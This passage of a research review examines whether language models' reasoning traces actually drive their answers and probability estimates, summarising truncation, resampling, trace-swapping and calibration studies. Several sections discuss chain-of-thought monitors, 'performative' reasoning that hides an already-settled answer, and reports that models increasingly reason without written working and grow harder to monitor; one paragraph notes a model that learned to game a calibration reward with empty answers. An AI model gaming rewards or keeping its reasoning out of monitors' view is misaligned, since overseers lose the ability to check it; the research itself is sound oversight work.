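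The match rates would be easier to interpret with a baseline, because ordinary runs also disagree with each other. In a smaller forecaster from the same family, the most common answer to a question made up an average of 66% of the samples at the lowest temperature and 30% at the highest. Two batches of ordinary runs would therefore sometimes have different most common answers, so some of the mismatches in the table were probably not caused by the missing reasoning.

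Where reasoning had an effect, it mostly strengthened an existing preference. The researchers compared the probabilities of the candidate answers before and after the model's own trace, and the leading candidate gained probability on about two-thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The researchers also sorted the test questions by how spread out the forced answers were. They measured the spread with the entropy H = −Σ p ln p over the eight most probable answers, which is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 if all eight are equally likely.

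| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group. But the highest group gained the same 4 points, and with about 100 questions in each group, differences this small could be due to chance. The practical result is better supported. When a simple classifier let the model skip its reasoning on questions it had apparently settled, the model used 30% to 47% fewer tokens, and its accuracy changed by at most about one point.

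#### Confidence can stay the same while the forecast changes

The high correlations are for answer confidence, which can stay the same while event likelihood changes. Suppose the model names Westminster Magistrates' Court for the rapper's hearing with 60% confidence when it doesn't reason, and the Old Bailey with 60% confidence when it does. The probability it can consistently give to Westminster has then fallen from 60% to at most 40%. The forced answer differed from the usual one on a third or more of the questions.

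A model can also judge from the prompt alone how hard a question looks, and its confidence may mostly reflect that judgment. Another reason not to apply the 0.90 to other models is that Eternis trained its forecasters by reinforcement learning on forecasting questions and told them in the prompts how the stated probability affects the score. A general model without this training might depend more on its trace.

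### Why the same number does not make the trace idle

A forced answer that matches the usual one does not show that the model ignores its trace, because the model may have two ways to reach the same number. Someone who normally multiplies on paper may also be able to work out 12 × 15 in their head and get the same answer, 180.

Even if the model's answers have the same distribution with and without reasoning, they may still depend on the trace. Suppose half of the highway traces focus on the queue and end at 90, and the other half focus on the tow truck and end at 70. Suppose also that, without reasoning, the model answers 90 half the time and 70 the other half. The distributions are identical, although the trace determined the answer in every ordinary run. Correlations between question averages, like those for the forecaster, are even less able to detect such a dependence.

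A forced answer that differs from the usual one is easier to interpret, but it isn't conclusive either. A model that normally reasons at length may have been trained on few empty or abruptly closed traces, so the unfamiliar format could itself change the number. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in Qwen3-8B, which often put its answer in a mathematical box at the end of its trace. When the researchers then asked for a single letter, the box biased the model towards "A", and its accuracy fell just as the trace became complete.

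### When models settle on an answer

Ballon and colleagues cut the reasoning traces of five open models at every tenth of their length, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options. After each cut, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer letter.

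Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. The models also gave steadily more probability to the answer they would eventually choose.

The gains came from what the traces contained about the question. Compared with no trace, the full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, random tokens of the same length changed it by at most about 4 points, and the original tokens in random order raised it by at most 11. This is good evidence that traces influence answers on hard questions, although Ballon and colleagues say they did not test whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

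More reasoning also raised the models' confidence in wrong answers about as fast as in right ones. On GPQA Diamond, between 7% and 11% of answers changed from right to wrong during the trace. If the same happens when models estimate how likely events are, a trace may move from a hesitant 60% to a firm 85% without giving better grounds for the higher estimate.

#### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would answer at each point in their reasoning with what a reader could tell from the text so far. They forced the models to answer at each point and also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations. The reader, or monitor, was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could name an answer or reply that the text did not yet indicate one.

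The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the model has effectively settled on its answer but goes on writing as if it had not. They do not mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the work, gives an example from a history question in its shorter account, *Reasoning Theater*. The probe predicted the right answer with high confidence before the model had finished reading the prompt, but the model still went through every option in its trace as if trying to recall a term. On a question about Python, by contrast, the model first leaned towards option B. At step 38 it wrote a point about the syntax that favoured option C, and the probe's prediction shifted sharply to C.

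To measure how common this is, the researchers compared how fast the two kinds of prediction improve along a trace. Suppose forced answers match the final answer 85% of the time at the start and 100% at the end, while the monitor improves from 30% to 100%. The forced answers gain 0.15 and the monitor gains 0.70, and the difference, 0.55, is the *performativity rate*. The researchers calculated this over short stretches of each trace and averaged the results. The table shows the rates on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of questions that mostly test recall.

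| Model and questions | Forced answer compared with monitor | Probe compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate differs sharply between easy and hard questions. The difference is much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the hard questions is far from zero. The rate can be near zero even when the text doesn't reveal everything. If the accuracy of forced answers were always 20 points above the monitor's, both would improve at the same speed and the rate would be zero. The rate also depends on how cautious the monitor is. A monitor more willing to guess would have named the answer earlier, which would have made the reasoning look less performative.

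Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" were about twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high. But individual phrases did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. A "but" or "still" in the highway trace could similarly indicate uncertainty about the item without marking where the model's estimate changed.

How hard a question is depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally predict the largest model's answers to MMLU-Redux questions early in the trace, but for the smallest model it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Newer models may therefore decide more of their answers before they write anything. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a written trace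 when their base model predicts text better. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take them up to 6 minutes.

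Everyday probability judgments are hard to place on this scale. Like an easy recall question, the highway item needs little working out, which suggests that models settle on a number early. Consistent with this, extra reasoning effort left the median ProbCOPA answers unchanged. But a model can answer a recall question by retrieving a stored fact, and there is no stored fact about how likely an unspecified accident is to slow traffic. Truncating ProbCOPA traces at each tenth would show directly how early models settle on their answers.

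### What a single step changes

Truncation at every tenth is too coarse to show which sentences matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to measure the effect of each step. Let s be the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and let V(s) be the probability that a rollout from s ends in the same answer as the original trace. The *advantage* of the next step a is

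A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

An advantage of 0.3 means that the step made the original answer 30 percentage points more likely. V(s) averages over all the steps the model might write next, so their advantages average to zero. A step gets a large advantage only if it makes the original answer much more likely than the other possible steps would on average.

One of the traces, for a competition geometry problem, contains two steps that look almost the same, both about a possible mistake. The earlier one suggests checking the setup of the problem and did not change the probability of the final answer. The later one suggests checking the coordinates of one point, which uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

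#### How rare the important steps are

Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts at every step. At that sample size, an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.1. A trace with hundreds of steps would therefore show many apparent jumps by chance alone. To avoid this, the researchers grouped neighbouring steps with similar values and looked for lasting changes in the level. They called a step *consequential* if there was at least a 95% probability that its advantage was greater than 0.1 in either direction.

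By this standard, only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Most of the data came from small Qwen3 models that solved mathematics problems step by step with their reasoning mode switched off. The share was even lower with reasoning mode on. Harder problem sets produced more responses with at least one consequential step, in line with the results on performative reasoning.

The researchers also ran one experiment outside mathematics, on a task closer to everyday judgment. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in reasoning mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model's agreement with the hinted answer rose from 37% to 95%. The hint apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began.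 This suggests that steps in a highway trace would also matter less if the prompt mentioned an earlier respondent's answer of 90.

#### Whether a reader can find them

Du and colleagues then tested whether the consequential steps could be identified from the text. They had four language models rate the steps of each solution and checked whether the consequential ones ranked near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.02 on their main metric, *PR-AUC*, because about 2% of the steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels are based on advantages estimated from 50 rollouts. Using half of the rollouts to predict labels derived from the other half, they estimated a ceiling of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

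The best judge scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training the models on steps with measured advantages helped mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the score reached 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on correct solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest in correct solutions, 8% to 16% were consequential, compared with a ceiling of 72%.

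The success with wrong answers may be partly because the consequential step in those solutions was often the one that stated the answer, so a judge could do well by picking out final answers. Poor performance on correct solutions is also less surprising given that advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and a reader of a single trace never sees those other continuations.

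These results still weaken inferences from coded traces. Even if a coder correctly labels a sentence as an alternative or a base rate, the label does not show that the sentence affected the probability estimate. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics, and it would be useful to know whether readers are any better at picking out the influential steps in short traces about traffic, which have only a handful of steps.

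#### Steps with no advantage and curves that rise anyway

A step with zero advantage may still be necessary. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but cannot skip. The model would do the multiplication in nearly every continuation, so including the original version does not change the resampled answers. Removing the working and preventing the model from redoing it would change them substantially. Resampling therefore tends to understate how much a model relies on steps it always takes.

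It is a mistake to read too much into a rising curve, because selecting traces by their final answer can itself make the curve rise. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, on average over traces that end in the correct answer, the probability of a correct answer never falls from one point to the next. The same holds for any final answer, including 80. Suppose the answer 80 currently has a probability of 0.5, and the next sentence is equally likely to raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Of the traces that end in the answer 80, four fifths go through the higher value and one fifth through the lower one. Their average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.68 only because of the selection.

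Individual curves are much less smooth. Bachmann and colleagues drew 128 rollouts from each point in traces for hard competition problems. Even among traces that ended correctly, the probability of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45%, depending on the model. Some sharp rises came from recognisable insights, such as noticing a symmetry, but others came from steps that looked trivial. Some curves stayed near zero until the end, usually because the model guessed the right answer without using its earlier reasoning. This happened in 20% of the correct traces from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B but in none from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

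A highway trace that lists several considerations and then ends with "I'd say 80" could produce the same kind of late jump, but the jump would be harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the considerations, or they may have already narrowed the answer to between 75 and 85, leaving only the choice of a round number.

### Adapting the measure to graded answers

Du and colleagues' definition of advantage counts a rollout as a success only if it ends in exactly the same answer. This suits multiple-choice questions and mathematics, but for a probability it treats 79 and 5 as equally different from 80. It is better to compare the whole distribution of final numbers before and after a step.

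The following example is invented. A highway trace ends at 80, and researchers draw ten rollouts from each of three points:

- **Before the tow truck:** 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 85, 85, 85, 90, 90
- **After the sentence about the tow truck:** 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85
- **After the next sentence, which says that most accidents slow traffic:** 75, 75, 75, 75, 75, 75, 75, 75, 80, 80

Three measures then give different pictures of the two sentences. The last column uses the Wasserstein distance.

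| Point in the trace | Share answering exactly 80 | Mean | Distance from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tow truck | 20% | 84 | – |
| After the tow truck | 20% | 76 | 8 |
| After the base rate | 20% | 76 | 4 |

By the original definition, both sentences have an advantage of zero, because two rollouts in ten end at 80 each time. The sentence about the tow truck lowered the mean estimate by 8 points. The sentence about the base rate made the answers agree much more closely, but the change in the mean doesn't show this because the mean stayed at 76. The distance reflects both effects but not their direction, so it is best to report it with the change in the mean.

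An earlier method that Du and colleagues discuss compares distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. This works for answers with no natural order, but it doesn't account for how far apart two numbers are, so a change from 80 to 85 counts the same as a change from 80 to 20. The divergence also becomes infinite if a number occurs in one sample but never in the other, which will happen often with only 50 rollouts.

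Because the distance can never be negative, two samples from the same distribution will almost always appear to differ a little. To allow for this, researchers could pool the numbers from both sides of a step, divide them at random into two groups and calculate the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times would show how large a distance chance alone tends to produce. If the answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 rollouts on each side give the change in the mean a standard error of 5 × √(2/50), or 1 point, so changes smaller than about 2 points would be hard to detect.

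Researchers should also analyze sentences that contain the estimate separately from the other sentences. Once "roughly 80" appears in the trace, nearly all the rollouts will end at 80, so the sentence will look decisive even if the earlier steps had already determined the estimate.

Resampling takes a lot of compute but is manageable for short traces. Ten steps with 50 rollouts each require 500 rollouts per trace, or 105,000 for one trace from each of ProbCOPA's 210 items. Much of this compute would be wasted on items where the answer hardly varies. If every rollout from the prompt ends at 85, every rollout from any later point in the model's own traces will also end at 85, so resampling cannot show that any step has an effect. To learn whether the model uses its trace on these items, researchers have to give it text that it would not have written itself.

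## Giving a model reasoning it did not write

If a model's own traces all end at 85, researchers can test whether the text matters by giving the model a trace that leads to a different answer. The easiest source is another model. Suppose model A writes a highway trace about blocked lanes and answers 90, while model B writes one about the tow truck and answers 70. Researchers put each trace into the other model's reasoning field, close the field and make the model answer. If the text determines the judgment, both models will answer 90 after the first trace and 70 after the second. If the text makes no difference, A will answer 90 and B will answer 70 after either trace.

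### Seven models and one another's traces

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran such an experiment with seven open reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. It has three parts:

- **MNLI** (1,599 items) and **SNLI** (1,514 items) give a short context and a statement. People chose whether the statement was true, undetermined or false.
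- **αNLI** (1,532 items) gives the beginning and end of a story. People chose which of two hypotheses better explained how one led to the other.

ChaosNLI contains items chosen for their ambiguity, such as those on which earlier annotators had disagreed. If the highway item were in the dataset, 60 people might call worse traffic "true" and 40 "undetermined", which would give a distribution of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

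Every model answered after reading every model's traces, which made 49 combinations for each part of the dataset. The models answered with a single letter. Chen and colleagues took the scores for all the possible letters at the first position of the answer and divided each score by their sum to get a probability for each label.

They measured accuracy, which is how often the most probable label was the correct one according to the dataset. They also measured how far the whole distribution was from people's, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For a model's distribution P and people's distribution Q, one first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then measures how far each is from M:

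JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

For example, suppose people split 80 to 20 between two labels and a model gives the labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. M is then 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is 0.024. Chen and colleagues define their score as the square root, here 0.155, which is a true distance. Both the divergence and its square root are zero when the distributions match, and unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both stay finite when one distribution gives a label no probability.

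Reasoning generally brought the models' judgments closer to people's. Every model except Seed-OSS had a lower divergence on all three parts with its own traces than without reasoning. Traces from other models usually lowered the divergence too.

### Dividing the variation between model and trace

To find out whether the scores depended more on the trace or on the model reading it, Chen and colleagues used *analysis of variance*. This method treats each score as a sum:

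yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the effect of having model i answer, βⱼ is the effect of using traces from model j, and εᵢⱼ is what the other terms don't explain. A small invented example shows how the equation works.

| | Blocked-lane trace | Tow-truck trace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Model B | 84 | 74 | 79 |
| Average | 83 | 72 | 77.5 |

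The squared differences between the four answers and their average, 77.5, add up to 131. Replacing each answer with the average for its trace gives a sum of 4 × 5.5² = 121, and replacing each with the average for its model gives 4 × 1.5² = 9. The trace therefore explains 121/131, or 92%, of the variation and the model explains 9/131, or 7%, which leaves 1/131, or 1%.

The next table gives the shares that Chen and colleagues found when the models read complete traces.

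| Part and score | Answering model | Trace | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| MNLI, divergence | 83.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| MNLI, rank correlation | 71.1% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| SNLI, accuracy | 0.2% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| SNLI, divergence | 67.7% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| SNLI, rank correlation | 81.7% | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| αNLI, accuracy | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| αNLI, divergence | 76.9% | 15.2% | 7.9% |
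| αNLI, rank correlation | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.5% |

Without a reasoning trace, the seven models' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 43.7% to 73.4%. Given Olmo 3's traces, all seven scored 60.9%, and given gpt-oss-20b's, all seven scored 67.2%. Their divergence from people, however, depended mostly on which model was answering. Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow the trace when choosing an answer but rely on their own preferences when distributing probability among the options.

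The rank correlation is Spearman's ρ between the model's ordering of the labels and people's. For αNLI, the correlation in the last row of the table only repeats the accuracy result, because two options can only be in the same order as people's (ρ = 1) or in the opposite order (ρ = −1). A model that picks the right option 89% of the time therefore has an average ρ of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

Chen and colleagues also cut each trace at every tenth of its length and repeated the analysis. The table shows the share of the variation the trace explained at some of these points.

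| Part of trace read | MNLI accuracy | MNLI divergence | SNLI accuracy | SNLI divergence | αNLI accuracy | αNLI divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 16.6% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 7.0% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 76.2% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 8.5% | 43.9% | 19.8% | 83.5% | 13.2% |
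| 100% | 99.5% | 8.7% | 98.6% | 22.2% | 99.4% | 15.2% |

The first row has to be zero because there is no text yet. Chen and colleagues describe the trace's influence on accuracy as modest until a sudden jump at the end. That description fits SNLI best, where the share more than doubles in the last tenth, while on αNLI the share rises much more steadily. The trace's share of the divergence never reaches a quarter on any part.

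### How far the split can be trusted

#### Averages can hide the effect of a trace

Each score in the analysis is an average over 1,500 or more items, so a trace can determine individual judgments without affecting the score. Suppose people split evenly between two labels on each of two items. One model's traces lead every reader to give the first label a probability of 0.9 on the first item and 0.1 on the second. Another model's traces do the reverse. Every answer is equally far from people's even split, so the average divergence is the same for both sets. The analysis would attribute none of the variation to the trace, even though changing the trace changes every probability by 0.8.

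The analysis also compares traces only with each other, not with having no trace. On MNLI, gpt-oss-20b had a divergence of 0.095 without reasoning and between 0.077 and 0.081 after reading a trace, depending on which model had written it. All seven sets of traces lowered the divergence by a similar amount, so little of that effect counts towards the trace's share.

Chen and colleagues checked that the fall in divergence was widespread and did not come from a few extreme items. They also argue that the small remainders rule out important interactions between model and trace. Neither point solves the problem of averaging, because neither shows how much results for the same item differ between traces. The researchers have published their raw scores, so it should be possible to analyse each item separately, using the probability of one label as the outcome instead of the distance from people's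 answers.

#### Copying the conclusion

The accuracy result may mostly reflect models copying the answer from the trace, which usually ends by naming it. Chen and colleagues, whose printed examples include the sentence "Therefore, A is correct," attribute the late jump in accuracy to such endings. They also ended the reasoning with the words "Based on the reasoning so far, the Answer is:", which direct the model to the trace.

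In a follow-up, *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers measured how much of the effect is copying. They gave weaker models traces from stronger ones, cut off at each tenth of their length, and made the weaker models answer at each cut. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, 94.5% of first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, 64.4% came earlier. The weaker models already differed in accuracy on MMLU-Pro before reading any of the trace, so they were partly using what they knew.

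The earlier text still helped when the weaker model could go on reasoning. In that condition, 88% of first correct answers on AIME came before the trace had stated the answer. The highway item is probably more like MMLU-Pro than AIME, because a model can link accidents to slower traffic without help. A swapped trace without a conclusion might therefore leave each model close to its usual estimate.

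Other experiments suggest that borrowed text can help even when it is a poor record of how to reach the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on traces swapped between unrelated arithmetic problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training, although none of the traces they wrote was a valid derivation. The quality of a trace can matter too. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models did worse on mathematics problems in widely used languages when given traces in languages with little training data, while traces in widely used languages could help with problems in those other languages.

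#### Sharper and flatter models

The model's large share of the divergence could partly come from how Chen and colleagues calculated the probabilities. A language model gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, and normally converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax gives token j the probability exp(sⱼ/T) / Σ exp(sₖ/T), where sⱼ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Chen and colleagues instead divided each logit by the sum of the logits. The table compares the two methods for three invented logits, and for the same logits with 10 added to each.

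| Method | Logits 20, 18, 17 | Logits 30, 28, 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Softmax, T = 10 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 |

Dividing the logits by their sum makes a clear preference look almost like indifference. The result also depends on how high a model's logits generally are, although adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change what the model writes. If one model's logits tend to be higher than another's, its distributions will look flatter, and the analysis will count this as an effect of the model.

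Chen and colleagues prefer this method because it avoids softmax's exponential rescaling, and they report that the logits were always positive. As a check, they repeated the MNLI analysis using softmax with a temperature of 10. The model's share of the divergence fell from 83.3% to 77.1%, and the trace's share rose from 8.7% to 13.3%. Using softmax removes the problem with the overall level of the logits. But a temperature of 10 still flattens the distributions severely, and models whose logits are more spread out will still look more decisive. Choosing a separate temperature for each model, so that all the models are equally decisive on average, would be more convincing.

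The rank correlations suggest that this doesn't explain everything, since they depend only on the order of the labels. The choice of model still explained 71.1% of the variation in them on MNLI and 81.7% on SNLI, so the models do seem to order the labels differently, whatever the trace. But once a trace has settled the first choice, only the order of the other two labels can vary, and both may be very unlikely.

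#### From label probabilities to stated numbers

In ChaosNLI, a probability of 0.6 for "true" measures how likely the model is to write one letter, and isn't a number the model stated. The corresponding human figure is the share of people who chose a label. In ProbCOPA, by contrast, each person gave a probability.

When a model is asked for a probability and its highway trace ends with "I'd say 80", the trace already contains the model's chosen answer. The accuracy results suggest that any model reading that trace would also write 80. If someone deletes the sentence, a model reading the trace has to weigh the blocked lanes against the tow truck, and the divergence results suggest that different models would then reach different numbers. Researchers could test these predictions with the same design by removing the figures from the traces, collecting stated probabilities from several models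 and analysing each item separately.

### Recovering the number from the text

Researchers can use the same edited traces to test sufficiency directly. They remove the final figure and every other statement of the estimate, such as "roughly 80" or "four times out of five". A reader, who can be a person or another model, then guesses the model's number from the question and the edited trace. A second reader guesses from the question alone.

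Suppose a model rates the highway item four times and answers 80, 65, 90 and 85. The reader who sees only the question knows that the model usually says 80 and guesses 80 every time, with errors of 0, 15, 10 and 5, or 7.5 on average. The reader who also sees the traces guesses 80, 70, 85 and 85, with an average error of 2.5. The traces have removed two-thirds of the error:

1 − 2.5/7.5 = 0.67

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes a similar test in which GPT-5 predicts a model's chosen option from its trace, and compares the results with random guessing. That baseline is too low for probability judgments, because models repeat a few round numbers so often that a predictor could beat it without reading the trace.

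It would also help to give a third reader a trace from the same item that ended in a different number. If this reader guesses as well as the reader with the right trace, the text conveys general information about the item but not what distinguished one answer from another. Researchers should run the test with and without phrases such as "highly likely", because a reader can convert these into a number using the verbal scale in the prompt.

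#### A reader for answer confidence

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, ran a related test for answer confidence. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 270 questions on facts and mathematics and stated its confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers varied how much it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the traces, listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. Podolak and Verma calculated the entropy of this prediction, which is high when the prediction spreads probability across several answers. They compared the entropy with DeepSeek's stated confidence in two ways.

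First, they measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, using the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a more confident score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the area was 0.85 for DeepSeek's confidence and 0.84 for the reader's entropy. Second, they correlated the two scores with each other. The correlation was low without any reasoning to read and rose to 0.57 in absolute value with the longest traces.

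Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all the information behind the stated confidence is accessible in the trace, but the correlation of 0.57 between the two scores suggests a weaker conclusion. Two scores can be equally good at detecting errors and still disagree about many individual questions, and at this correlation the ranking by one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

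The reader also never had to guess a percentage, so the test does not show that anyone could recover "85%" from the text. Two sets of instructions may also have helped the reader. Its instructions for listing candidates told it to include the correct answer, which brings in its own knowledge. DeepSeek's instructions told it to keep reassessing its confidence while reasoning, and the researchers did not remove statements such as "I'm pretty confident about that," which appears in the printed example.

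Their other results do suggest that reasoning affects answer confidence. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's confidence scored 0.56 at separating right from wrong answers, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it scored 0.80. On factual questions, confidence became more informative even though accuracy did not improve. But the result may not carry over to the highway item, because these questions have definite answers and a trace can reveal doubt by naming several candidates.

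### Prescribing a procedure

Researchers can tell a model how to reason instead of giving it a finished trace. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability. Four models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered 100 questions about events in late 2024.

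The table shows some of the results. The second column is the average distance of the forecasts from 50%. The third is the change in Brier score compared with the plain request, so negative values are better.

| Instruction | Average forecast | Distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Start from a base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
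| Imagine 100 similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Consider different scenarios | 44.4% | 14.7 points | −0.007 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, none of the instructions made forecasts significantly more accurate. In a simpler analysis, the two instructions about base rates and one other produced small but significant gains in accuracy. Bayesian reasoning made forecasts more extreme and significantly less accurate in both analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues don't establish why, but it may be because the model has to invent the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires, as GPT-4o invented the base rates in Li and Rui's study.

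A second experiment combined instructions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no instructions significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis. The average forecast was 38.4% when the instructions combined a base rate with 100 similar cases. It was 50% when instructions written by experienced forecasters required the model to state odds, imagine related events and update the odds for each. Those instructions made the forecasts significantly less accurate.

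A prescribed procedure can therefore shift a model's forecasts considerably without improving them. The written reasoning may not have caused the shift, because the instruction is still in the prompt when the model gives its number. The words "historical frequency" might lower the estimate even if the reasoning that follows has no effect. To test this, researchers could generate traces with the instruction, remove the figures and give the traces to a model that has only the plain request. If that model's forecasts shift in the same way, the written reasoning is enough to cause the change.

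### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can change a model's numbers and its reasoning together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state its confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards being right, and the second is a penalty equal to the Brier score. A model that states 0.8 gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

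p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right. The first term is necessary. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the penalty alone on its whole output, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect score.

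One reward depends on the answer and the stated confidence, and another depends on whether the analysis is present. Neither measures whether the analysis explains the confidence. To test whether the analysis mattered, the researchers told the trained model to leave it out, and they added one to a model trained only to give correct answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for questions like those in training and for six other sets of questions.

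| Training reward | Uncertainty analysis | Similar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The uncertainty analysis improved calibration in both models, but the reward had a much larger effect. About four-fifths of the total improvement remained when the specially trained model wrote no analysis. That model still reasoned about the question before answering, so the result applies only to the uncertainty analysis, not the whole trace.

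Resampling provides similar evidence. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and had the model write new analyses, its confidence usually changed little. It varied noticeably more when the model also wrote a new solution. The small changes with a fixed answer could mean that the analyses have little influence on confidence, or that the model writes much the same analysis each time.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains useful information. They deleted the stated confidence from the outputs and trained other models to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of models on outputs without an analysis. The analysis helped predictors with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did equally well without it, apparently because it could evaluate the solution directly. This resembles the sufficiency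 test, except that the predictors predicted whether the answer was right, not which confidence the model had stated.

On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 even though the analyses often stayed generic and did not refer to particular solution steps. When the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples with more specific analyses by DeepSeek-R1, the error fell slightly further, to 0.08, and the confidence became clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Better analyses may therefore help, but a model can learn to give well-calibrated numbers even when its analyses explain little.

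This may be why Eternis's forecaster, whose training also rewarded good probabilities, gave similar confidence with and without its trace, while Podolak and Verma's model needed to reason first. This kind of reward can be used for event likelihood only if the event has a known outcome, so it can't be used for the highway item.

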